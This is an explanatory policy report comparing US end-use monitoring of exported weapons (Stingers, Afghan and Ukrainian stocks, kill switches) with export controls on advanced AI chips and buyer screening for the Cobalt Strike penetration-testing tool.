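The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers commercial sales, which also carry end-use and retransfer conditions (Congressional Research Service, 2026). When an American company applies for an export licence, officials check the parties to the deal against a watch list of about 295,000 names. They then select some deals for closer checks before granting the licence, between licensing and shipment, or after delivery. Embassy staff try to confirm that the buyer exists, ordered the goods and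 can store them securely.

In the 2025 fiscal year the State Department began more than 390 of these checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It judged 27% of the closed cases unfavourable, down from more than a third of 341 cases the year before.

The rate of diversion across all exports is presumably much lower than 27%, because officials choose to check deals that already look suspicious. An unfavourable result also need not mean that anything has gone missing. The most common reason in 2025 was that someone refused to cooperate (55 cases). Officials could not confirm an order or delivery in 20 cases, and could not confirm that a foreign party existed in nine. Some of these checks are useful as vetting because they happen before the goods leave, when the State Department can still refuse the licence if a buyer won't answer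 questions.

### Stingers for the Afghan resistance

The United States had much less control over the Stinger missiles that the CIA sent, from 1986, to the mujahideen, the rebels fighting the Soviet army in Afghanistan. The Stinger is a heat-seeking missile that one person can carry and fire from the shoulder, and it can bring down an airliner as well as a military helicopter.

The CIA delivered the missiles to Pakistan's Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), which trained the crews and decided which rebel parties and commanders received them. In effect, the United States vetted the ISI as a distributor and relied on it to vet the users. The ISI favoured Islamist parties, whose aims were closer to Pakistan's than to those of the United States.

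The ISI, which distributed the Stingers, reportedly required commanders to return a spent launch tube before giving them another missile, much as the CIA later did with TOW missiles in Syria. Even so, Iran obtained several Stingers from one Afghan faction in 1987. The faction said the Iranians had seized them, but others suspected it had sold them.

Estimates of how many Stingers were supplied differ widely. Alan Kuperman's *The Stinger Missile and U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* (1999) puts the number at around 1,000, while Steve Coll's *Ghost Wars* (2004) gives 2,000 to 2,500. Coll reports that the CIA thought about 600 were still at large in 1996. If so, between about a quarter and 60% of the missiles were missing, depending on the total. A supplier that doesn't choose the final users may also lose track of how many weapons it needs to find.

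The CIA tried to buy the missiles back in the 1990s, with about $65 million from Congress. According to Coll, it typically paid $80,000 to $150,000 for each missile. Estimates of how many it recovered range from under 100 to a few hundred, and the agency has never published a count. At $150,000 each, $65 million would have bought about 430 missiles. If the agency spent the whole budget and recovered only 100, the average cost was $650,000 per missile.

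The buyback reached only people who were willing to sell, which was a more basic weakness than its price. Someone who wanted to shoot down an aircraft was less likely to sell than a commander who wanted money. Coll recounts that after the Taliban took Kabul, a CIA officer offered to buy their 53 Stingers, and they refused because they might need the missiles against Iran. Owners also learn from a high price that their missiles are valuable, which gives them a reason to wait for a better offer.

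Nobody is known to have shot down a Western airliner with one of the missing missiles, which had been among the worst fears. The missiles' batteries and other parts deteriorated over the years. This may have disabled more of them than the CIA did, but it took much longer than a supplier would like.

### The Afghan army disappears

By 2021 the United States was arming an Afghan government it had helped create, and it had had two decades to choose units, train soldiers and send inspectors. Yet a 2020 audit by the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction found that the Pentagon had failed to account for nearly 60% of the sensitive items on the enhanced list during the previous year's inventory.

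The Taliban entered Kabul in August 2021, and the Afghan army dissolved. In a 2022 report to Congress, the Pentagon estimated that the army had been holding $7.12 billion worth of American-funded equipment, out of $18.6 billion supplied since 2005. The $7.12 billion included more than 300,000 weapons, mostly small arms, and more than 40,000 vehicles.

The United States spent roughly $80 billion on the Afghan forces over two decades, including salaries and training. Some politicians have wrongly said that the Taliban captured that much or more in weapons. Even the $7.12 billion overstates what the Taliban could use. Much of the equipment needed repair, and American troops disabled more than 70 aircraft at Kabul airport before they left, which they could do only because they were still on site.

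The collapse removed everything that Golden Sentry depends on. The officials who had promised not to retransfer the weapons had fled or lost their posts, the embassy staff who counted the weapons had gone, and the Taliban had made no such promise. The United States had never supplied the Taliban, so it could not threaten to withhold their next shipment.

In 2023 the United Nations team that monitors sanctions on the Taliban reported that militant groups linked to the Taliban and al-Qaeda were passing NATO-calibre weapons, the kind the former Afghan army had used, to the Afghan branch of Islamic State. In 2025 the team reported that several al-Qaeda affiliates, including the Pakistani Taliban, were getting captured weapons from the Taliban or buying them on the black market.

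Serial numbers provide firmer evidence for a few individual weapons. In April 2025 the Washington Post reported that the US military had confirmed that the United States originally supplied Afghan forces with 63 weapons that Pakistani authorities later seized from militants. Like the weapons recovered from Islamic State, these cannot show how many others crossed the border. They do show that investigators can still use an inventory to trace a weapon after the recipient has ceased to exist.

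The BBC reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that Taliban representatives had told the UN sanctions committee that about half of roughly one million captured weapons and pieces of equipment were unaccounted for. The Americans had a similar problem accounting for equipment. Some of the missing items may have gone to militants, but others may be broken or held by local commanders who keep no records.

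### Counting missiles during a war

Ukraine's government survived, unlike Afghanistan's, but much of the country was too dangerous for inspectors. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the State Department suspended routine Blue Lantern checks in Ukraine and relied on the Ukrainian embassy in Washington to verify transactions, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. Limited site visits resumed in the 2023 fiscal year.

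Golden Sentry had more to monitor, because by June 2023 Ukraine had received about $1.699 billion worth of items on the enhanced list, including Javelin and Stinger missiles. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that inventories were overdue for more than $1.005 billion of these items, or 59% by value. The supply hubs had too few staff, staff in Ukraine could not travel freely, and the Pentagon had no procedure for monitoring in a war zone until December 2022.

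As in the Syrian audit, incomplete records are not evidence that weapons are missing. An uncounted missile may still be in its depot, or a Ukrainian soldier may have fired it at a tank. DoD OIG said it had not tried to determine whether any weapons had been diverted.

The counting then improved quickly. Between June 2023 and May 2024, the share of items that met the inventory rules rose from 40% to 88%, even though the number of items grew by 81%, according to DoD OIG's *Follow-Up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024). For every 100 items at the start, there were 181 at the end, but the number that did not meet the rules fell by almost two-thirds, from 60 to about 22.

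American inspectors did not personally see 88% of the items, however. The December 2022 procedure let Ukrainian forces count weapons near the fighting and report the results themselves. DoD OIG credits much of the improvement to these reports and to better recording of serial numbers before shipment. Self-reporting is a sensible compromise because American inspectors can't do much at the front, but it leaves the supplier partly relying on the recipient's word. The system greatly helps an honest army with poor records, but a corrupt officer could report a stolen missile as fired and would be hard to catch.

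Weapons that reached Ukraine through other countries were also hard to monitor. An ally that had bought American missiles could give them to Ukraine with the State Department's consent. But nobody was required to tell the American monitors in Kyiv that a shipment was coming, so they did not always know which missiles to look for.

The Intercept (2025) cites Ukraine as a case where better tracking stopped more leaks. That may be true, because a Ukrainian officer who expects the missiles to be counted has more reason not to divert them. But the figures measure how many inventories were complete, and no comparable figure exists for how many weapons leaked before or after tracking improved.

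The Pentagon has repeatedly said that it has found no credible evidence of illicit diversion of the weapons it gave Ukraine. US European Command repeated this for April to June 2026 in *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026), a quarterly report to Congress by the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve. The command helps to deliver the weapons, and the inspector general reported its statement without auditing it. The statement still deserves some weight because the war has been watched exceptionally closely, Russia would gladly publicise a trafficked Javelin, and four years is long enough for a large black market to become visible.

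A 2022 Pentagon inspector general's report described several theft schemes that Ukraine's security service had broken up, including one in which members of a volunteer battalion took 60 rifles. Such rifles get only routine checks, so even a perfect inventory of the sensitive items would not have revealed the loss.

The Pentagon's statement also leaves out weapons that Russia captures. American officials do not count battlefield capture as illicit diversion, and Ukraine reports known or suspected cases separately. The distinction makes sense for judging whether Ukraine has kept its promises, because losing a missile in a retreat doesn't break them. But a supplier worried about Russian engineers taking a captured missile apart should count it as a loss. Investigators may not examine these cases closely. GAO describes a case in a country it does not name, where an adversary was reported in April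 2022 to have obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The Pentagon's tracker listed the missile's serial number and showed the case as closed in 2024, but the official responsible said he had never investigated it.

### What inspection depends on

In both Afghanistan and Ukraine, American officials had failed to complete the required counts for roughly 60% of the sensitive equipment, although one audit measured that share by number of items and the other by value. Those figures alone would have given a supplier little reason to expect that the Afghan state would then collapse within weeks, while the Ukrainian state would survive and help to fix its records.

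Inspections can catch and deter dishonest storekeepers, but they do not help an army hold its depots. A complete inventory in Kabul in July 2021 would have given the Americans a more precise record of what they lost in August, but it would not have kept any rifles from the Taliban. Rationing, as with the TOW missiles, deals better with the risk of depots being captured.

The Stinger programme falls between these two cases. There was no collapse when the missiles began to leak, and Pakistan remained a partner throughout. But the Americans relied on the ISI to tell them where the missiles went, and Afghan commanders had no agreement with Washington allowing inspectors to count their stock.

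Monitoring can also fail when the recipient is stable and friendly. In Israel, the share of sensitive items for which the Pentagon kept records fell from 69% before the Gaza war to 44% in November 2024, according to Defense News (2025). Investigators blamed staff shortages and changed conditions in Israel. Monitoring got worse as deliveries grew, because a war increases the number of weapons to count and makes them harder to count.

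American support for monitoring in Ukraine has also had gaps. According to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve, the State Department bureau that supplies Ukraine's police and border guards has had no outside monitoring contractor since March 2023, and its own staff cannot travel close to the front. The bureau said in 2026 that the number of items was growing faster than its staff could handle and that it was seeking a new contractor.

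### Switching weapons off

A remote signal might disable a captured weapon that inspectors can't reach. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, argued for this in *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, published in Scientific American in September 2014, soon after Islamic State captured weapons from the Iraqi army. He pointed out that the owner of a stolen phone could disable it remotely, while an army could do nothing about a stolen tank. He also mentioned a proposal to give Syrian rebels Stinger missiles that would work only in a particular area.

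A supplier could build such a control in several ways, each with its own weakness. If a weapon works until it receives a shutdown signal, a thief can remove the antenna or keep the weapon shielded. An enemy who learns to send the signal could disable an entire army's missiles. If the weapon instead needs a fresh code every month, it stops working by default and needs no antenna, but a surrounded unit that has lost contact with its headquarters may find its missiles expiring when it most needs them. A weapon that works only in one area has to know where it is, and both sides in Ukraine routinely jam and falsify satellite positioning signals. (AI chips that report their location raise some of the same difficulties, although nobody's life depends on a chip working that minute.)

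Whether the switch is worthwhile depends heavily on the enemy's chance of triggering it. Suppose, hypothetically, that an army has 1,000 missiles and will lose 50 of them to the enemy. A switch disables all 50, but it also wrongly blocks 2% of the other 950, or 19 missiles. Giving up 19 shots to deny the enemy 50 seems a good trade if the enemy can't trigger the switch. But if there is a 5% chance that the enemy finds a way to switch off all 950, the army's expected loss rises by about 47 missiles to about 66, which is more than the 50 it denies the enemy. This average also understates the harm, because the enemy would probably switch off all the missiles at once, just before attacking.

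The United States does accept locks on its own nuclear weapons, which cannot be used without a code. An unauthorised nuclear explosion would be far worse than a bomb that fails to work, so it makes sense to accept some risk of failure. But a soldier facing a tank will care much more about whether the missile fires today than about who might own it next year.

Soldiers and their governments would also have to trust the supplier, and the Starlink restrictions on Ukraine's drones in October 2026 gave them good reason not to. In March 2025, after the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, European politicians had already asked whether Washington could remotely disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold their countries. The Pentagon said the aircraft had no kill switch. A supplier that openly installed a kill switch might lose sales to a competitor that didn't, and would then have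 no control over those buyers.

Zittrain's proposal is most plausible for large, expensive systems that already contain computers, such as air-defence batteries. It would be much less useful for the weapons that spread from Afghanistan. A rifle is mechanical, and a gunsmith who can repair one can probably remove an electronic lock from it.

Suppliers can already revoke access to complex weapons, though more slowly and less reliably, because these weapons need parts and repairs. Ukraine can service its American howitzers in the field but depends on foreign workshops for major repairs to its Patriot air-defence systems, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve. Anyone who captured a Patriot battery would not have access to those workshops. But approved users depend on this support too. When American contractors left Afghanistan in 2021, the Afghan air force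 struggled to keep its aircraft flying in the last months of the war. The Taliban could use the rifles they captured without any contractor support.

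## Advanced AI chips and their licensed buyers

An AI chip is a processor that does the huge amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Most of the powerful ones are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, and developers link thousands of them in a data centre to train a large model. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since 2022, partly because AI developed with them could have military uses.

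People can use an AI chip from another continent. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia, for example, can rent computing time to a company in Shanghai over the internet without moving the chips. Inspecting the data centre confirms only where the chips are, so the supplier also has to know who is using them.

### How the United States vets a buyer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. A seller that needs a licence must tell BIS who the buyer is and what the chips are for. BIS either reviews the application case by case or applies a presumption of denial, meaning it will normally refuse. The rules also cover retransfer, so a foreign owner may need a licence to send American chips to another country or to another company in the same country.

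BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and other organisations that it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to send them American goods that other buyers might receive without one. By contrast, BIS vets trusted buyers once for validated end-user status, and sellers can then supply them without a separate licence for each order. BIS created a version of this status for data centres in 2024 but abolished it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

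Sellers must also act on warning signs. Under US export law, a seller "knows" that a buyer will divert goods if it is aware of a high probability of it, and deliberately avoiding the evidence is no defence. If a buyer won't say where the chips are going, for example, the seller has to resolve the doubt before shipping them.

### What Chinese companies can buy

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip two generations behind its best. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. BIS reviews applications for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips case by case, provided that the seller meets several conditions:

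- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples to confirm that the chips perform as the application describes.
- The buyer must carry out know-your-customer checks, a practice from banking in which a company verifies its customers' identity and ownership, on anyone who uses the chips remotely.
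- The applicant must list any remote users who are based in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent company is.

The presumption of denial still applies to a Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data centre outside China. Although the chips would be further from China's army, foreign data centres are where American officials have had the most trouble identifying the real customer.

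By 11 May, BIS had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers under this policy, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. Nvidia and AMD had not shipped any of the chips by that date. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended in October, but in November it said it had stopped shipping them, as The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

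Beijing has been restricting these imports too, to encourage companies to use Chinese processors. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Sales of $2.4 billion would come to $4,000 a chip, far below the going price, so the two figures are hard to reconcile unless Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold.

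As of early December 2026, a Chinese company can lawfully buy an H200 if the US and Chinese governments both allow it and Nvidia is willing to sell. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred.

### New names and third countries

The Entity List identifies companies by name, but a listed company can change its name or set up a new company. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that some listed companies have traded through affiliates that were not on the list. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule that would have automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed parties.

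The United States suspended that rule within weeks as part of a trade truce, in exchange for China suspending its restrictions on rare earth exports. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), exporters must still investigate ownership when they see warning signs. So a seller may have to find out whether a listed company owns most of its customer, even though that ownership would not automatically place the customer under the same restrictions.

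Smugglers have also relied on buyers in third countries. Until November 2026, sellers did not need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in such a country, which imports the chips legally and re-exports them to China. The shell company then disappears. Because it was never meant to last, its clean record is weak evidence that it can be trusted.

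Real companies can be hard to judge as well. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it helped supply China with restricted chips. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to New York Times reporting that Lau and colleagues summarise. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. By then US officials reportedly suspected that a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing calls the espionage allegations unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

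### The Super Micro servers

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that assembles Nvidia's chips into complete machines. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people connected with the company: a co-founder who sat on its board, a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor. They did not charge Super Micro itself, which says the alleged conduct broke its policies.

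According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023. The co-founder and the sales manager allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Servers worth at least $510 million went on to China after assembly in the United States, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). The servers held H100, H200 and B200 chips. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which China still can't buy.

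The alleged scheme also defeated checks after delivery. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that in December 2025 the contractor helped stage "dummy" servers and made false statements to a Commerce Department officer. The officer had come to inspect servers that were supposedly in storage but had already gone to China.

The contractor pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the sales manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Most of the allegations have not yet been tested in court, and it is unclear how much of the $2.5 billion beyond the first $510 million reached China.

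If the indictment is right, better vetting of the Southeast Asian company might have achieved little, because people on the seller's side were helping it pass. Arms exporters mostly worry about dishonest recipients, but in this case the supplier's own staff allegedly arranged the orders. A salesperson who earns money from a large order also has a reason not to ask who it is for.

A whistleblower could help in such a case. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that BIS collects. The Senate has passed the bill, but the House had not when Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reported the vote. A scheme on this scale needs warehouse workers, accountants and shippers, and the reward might attract some of them.

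### How many chips get through?

Another case gives a price for converting these values into rough numbers of chips. In October 2026 prosecutors charged the owner of a Californian computer company with smuggling $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. One order of 27 servers with H100 chips came to about $7.6 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. That is about $281,000 a server. A standard server of this kind has eight chips, so the price was about $35,000 per chip, including its share of the rest of the server.

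The table applies that price to the main publicly reported figures. One comes from a Financial Times investigation that Transformer cites, and another from the office of Senator Mike Rounds, which counted at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each.

| Evidence | Value | Chips at $35,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Californian computer company, 2023–24 | $300 million | about 8,600 |
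| Super Micro servers, minimum diverted | $510 million | about 14,600 |
| Eight networks, minimum | $800 million | about 23,000 |
| Financial Times, three months | $1 billion | about 29,000 |
| Super Micro servers, all orders in the scheme | $2.5 billion | about 71,000 |

The rows may overlap, so they can't simply be added up. Newer chips cost more than the H100, and buyers in China may pay a premium, so the true numbers of chips could be lower. But the table also leaves out undiscovered deals.

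The best-known estimate of the total is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide largely because any such estimate has to start from reported deals and then guess how many went unreported. The low end now looks doubtful. Grunewald told Transformer that a single large shipment can contain 10,000 GPUs, and the Super Micro case alone involves more than that, though spread over two years.

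Nvidia long disputed that there was a problem, and in 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That position is hard to maintain after a guilty plea, and the company now argues more modestly that smuggling is a losing proposition. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) quotes a spokesman who said that data centres are massive and complex, and that Nvidia provides no support or repairs for restricted products.

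Modern chips fail, and a data centre that can't get replacements or technical help will presumably run less well, much as a captured Patriot battery would. This makes a smuggled chip worth less than a legal one, but it doesn't show that people won't buy smuggled chips. People who allegedly paid for $510 million worth of servers seem to have accepted the lower value, and a buyer can order spares.

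The scale of legal supply is a better reason to doubt the importance of smuggling. BIS was willing to license 880,000 chips in a few months, more than six times the median estimate for smuggling in 2024. For chips like the H200, smuggling may add fairly little to what China could get lawfully, at least while both governments allow the sales and Nvidia makes them. Smuggling matters more for Blackwell chips, which BIS does not license for China.

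There is some technical evidence that Chinese developers have used those chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study of leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The study found numerical patterns in the models that suggest training on Blackwell hardware. But the patterns don't show where the hardware was. A developer could have used smuggled chips in China or rented chips in Malaysia, and the renting may have been legal.

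### Renting instead of buying

BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. In October 2023 it barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing power to China.

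Renting chips may have been a bigger gap than smuggling. A Chinese developer that could rent the newest chips, apparently without breaking the law, had less reason to risk buying them from criminals. The approved owner had not diverted the chips in the usual sense, since it still held them in the approved building, but a barred company was able to use them.

BIS tried to close the gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is about the computing power of 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips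 Abroad* (2026). BIS counts linked data centres together if they operate as one. The rule also introduced a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned recipients, and dropped an unenforced control on exports of model weights.

The rule also covers how chips are used after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks and later starts renting them to a Chinese AI company above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that requires a licence, although the chips haven't moved. This applies even to an operator that had no part in importing them. Few of the arms rules in earlier sections go this far, since most set conditions on the object and its holder and rely on the holder's promise about use.

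BIS still has to find out about the change. The rule requires sellers to ask how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use. The duty also extends to customers' customers. Holland & Knight explain that it applies when a data centre rents to a permitted company that is training a model for a Chinese one. A chip seller in California may struggle to discover this about a tenant's client in Jakarta, two contracts away.

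The legal basis is uncertain as well. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power, and that Congress has not passed the bill. BIS now says that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, which will surprise companies that relied on its earlier advice.

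Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence, so it is too early to say how well the rule works. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that rented chips were important. The rule could also make smuggling more profitable, since developers who lose their rented chips will still want computing power.

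Before the rule came out, Nvidia had reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). This would rule out companies that mainly serve Chinese customers, but a large company could meet the requirement and still rent thousands of chips to such customers.

### Checking where a chip is

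Location verification is a way to check where a chip is without sending an inspector. Many modern AI chips can sign a message with a secret key, which proves which chip sent it. A server at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable message, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The server measures how long this takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be.

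Suppose that a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia and the server is in Singapore. If the signed reply arrives after 8 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 300,000 km/s × 0.008 s = 2,400 km in total. The chip is therefore at most 1,200 km away. Shenzhen, the nearest big Chinese technology centre, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. (Light moves about a third more slowly in optical fibre, and cables don't run straight, so the real time would be longer.)

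This test can confirm that a chip is where it should be, but can't prove that it isn't, because a slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is but never closer. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip is at most 3,000 km from the server. It could be in Shenzhen, or near the server on a slow connection. Adding servers in more places helps, because a chip that is where it should be then has more chances to give a fast reply to one of them.

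A fake server would fail the test because it has no genuine chip to sign the message. But the missing Super Micro servers were supposedly in storage, and a machine that's switched off can't reply either. To catch such fraud, the supplier would have to require owners to switch on their chips at regular intervals and treat a missing reply as a warning sign. It would then have to send inspectors to investigate chips that are merely broken or still in their boxes. The method also assumes that nobody can extract the secret key from a chip, because anyone who did could have a different machine reply from the right place.

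Even if it works perfectly, location verification doesn't identify a chip's user. A chip in Malaysia responds just as quickly whether a local hospital or a Chinese military laboratory is renting it. Location verification therefore helps against smuggling but is of almost no use against renting, so BIS has to rely on data centres' customer records for that.

Nvidia introduced software for locating its chips, called Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. It uses data from the servers and the time signals take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It also plans physical inspections after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new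 strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer that fails to comply, and that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. By May, BIS had approved almost nine times as many chips for Chinese buyers alone.

Nvidia has been much less willing to let anyone switch off a chip remotely. In 2025 it argued publicly that a built-in kill switch would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. Soldiers might object to a kill switch in a missile for the same reasons, but an accidental shutdown is usually less serious for a chip, because its owner can wait a day for the supplier to fix it.

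The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would turn some of these checks into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro charges. Reports differ on what that version requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a statement from the House committee on China, reports that it requires location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) ("Chip Security Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee") reports that it does not force companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off, and accepts existing security practices instead. The difference matters because existing practices did not stop the servers from reaching China.

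The last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include the act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not by 4 December. The version the House committee approved gave the commerce secretary a year to write rules for reporting unauthorised movements of chips and changes of end user. If the final text keeps that deadline, companies may not have to follow those rules until late 2027.

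## Hacking tools sold only to approved customers

The US export rules that cover AI chips also cover some software, including Cobalt Strike, which security professionals use to imitate a skilled attacker. Companies hire these professionals to break into their networks so that staff can practise detecting a real intrusion. Once inside, the testers use Cobalt Strike to control compromised computers from a server elsewhere. Fortra, the American company that sells it, wants it to behave much like real malicious software, so a copy is about as useful to a criminal as to a customer.

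### Screening the buyers

Fortra screens every order and every request for a trial version. It looks for signs of deception, checks foreign applicants against US sanctions lists, and considers whether applicants have a plausible use for the tool. Buyers must agree to use it ethically and to follow US export controls, and some must also sign a more detailed end-use statement. Fortra makes the trial version worse at evading defences. The full version puts a customer identifier in the files it generates, so an investigator with a subpoena can ask Fortra whose licence produced them.

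Raphael Mudge, who created Cobalt Strike and ran the company that first sold it, recalls a trial request from a detective in a small-town police department. The department was real and the email address belonged to it, but the company couldn't see why a small police force would need the tool, so it refused. A few days later it received an oddly written follow-up from the same address, under the name "Minolta Copier". The company concluded that someone had hacked the department and was writing from its copier's email account, so it phoned the department to warn them. Checking only the applicant's identity would probably have let this request through, and the same might happen at an AI company that verifies security professionals.

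MDSec, which sells a rival tool called Nighthawk, also uses price as a filter. Nighthawk's price and minimum order are high enough that most enquiries come from established security teams. MDSec doesn't let prospective customers try Nighthawk on their own machines, because it considers such trials one of the most likely ways for a product to leak.

However, a high price doesn't deter rich criminals. Conti was a gang that used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its leaked internal chats, which Krebs on Security (2022) examined, indicate that it spent about $60,000 to get Cobalt Strike. Half paid for the licence, and half went to a legitimate company that secretly bought it for the gang. That company could presumably pass an identity and address check, because both were genuine. The customer identifier was probably a better defence than any question on the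 application form, since it could have led investigators back to the company.

### Copies without customers

Other criminals stole older versions of Cobalt Strike and altered ("cracked") them, according to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023). Criminals can pass cracked copies to each other without placing an order that Fortra could screen.

Microsoft estimates that hackers used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years. It also linked ransomware associated with these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. The attacks delayed scans, laboratory results and chemotherapy. Attackers working in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran also used cracked copies. Fortra has since changed the software to block the methods that criminals used to crack older versions, but this doesn't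 affect the copies they already have.

In 2023 Microsoft and Fortra went to court alongside Health-ISAC, a non-profit through which healthcare organisations share warnings about security threats. They didn't know exactly who the criminals were, but they could find the servers the criminals used to control victims' computers. On 31 March a federal court in New York allowed them to disrupt those servers. They could then notify internet providers and emergency response teams, who helped take the servers offline, which cut the criminals off from the infected computers.

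The case included copyright claims because the criminals had altered and misused both companies' code. That misuse was probably easier to prove than who had attacked which hospital.

Police used a similar approach in June 2024, when Britain's National Crime Agency led an operation against 690 instances of malicious Cobalt Strike software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of them (86%) were offline. Police took down some servers themselves and notified providers about others.

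A takedown doesn't delete the software. A criminal who has kept a copy can rent another server and start again, and Microsoft said in 2023 that it fully expected criminals to try. Takedowns work at all only because Cobalt Strike has to communicate with its victims over the internet, which gives investigators something to find. (Someone running leaked model weights on a private computer doesn't have to contact anyone.)

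### What an 80% fall means

In 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years. According to ITPro, this is a daily count, so it includes only the copies that Fortra and its partners can see in use on a given day and excludes those that criminals have stored but are not using.

The daily count depends on how often criminals set up new servers and how long each server lasts. If they set up 10 a day and each lasts 50 days, 10 × 50 = 500 servers are running on an average day. If faster takedowns cut each server's life to 10 days, the count drops by 80%, to 10 × 10 = 100, even though criminals are setting up as many servers as before.

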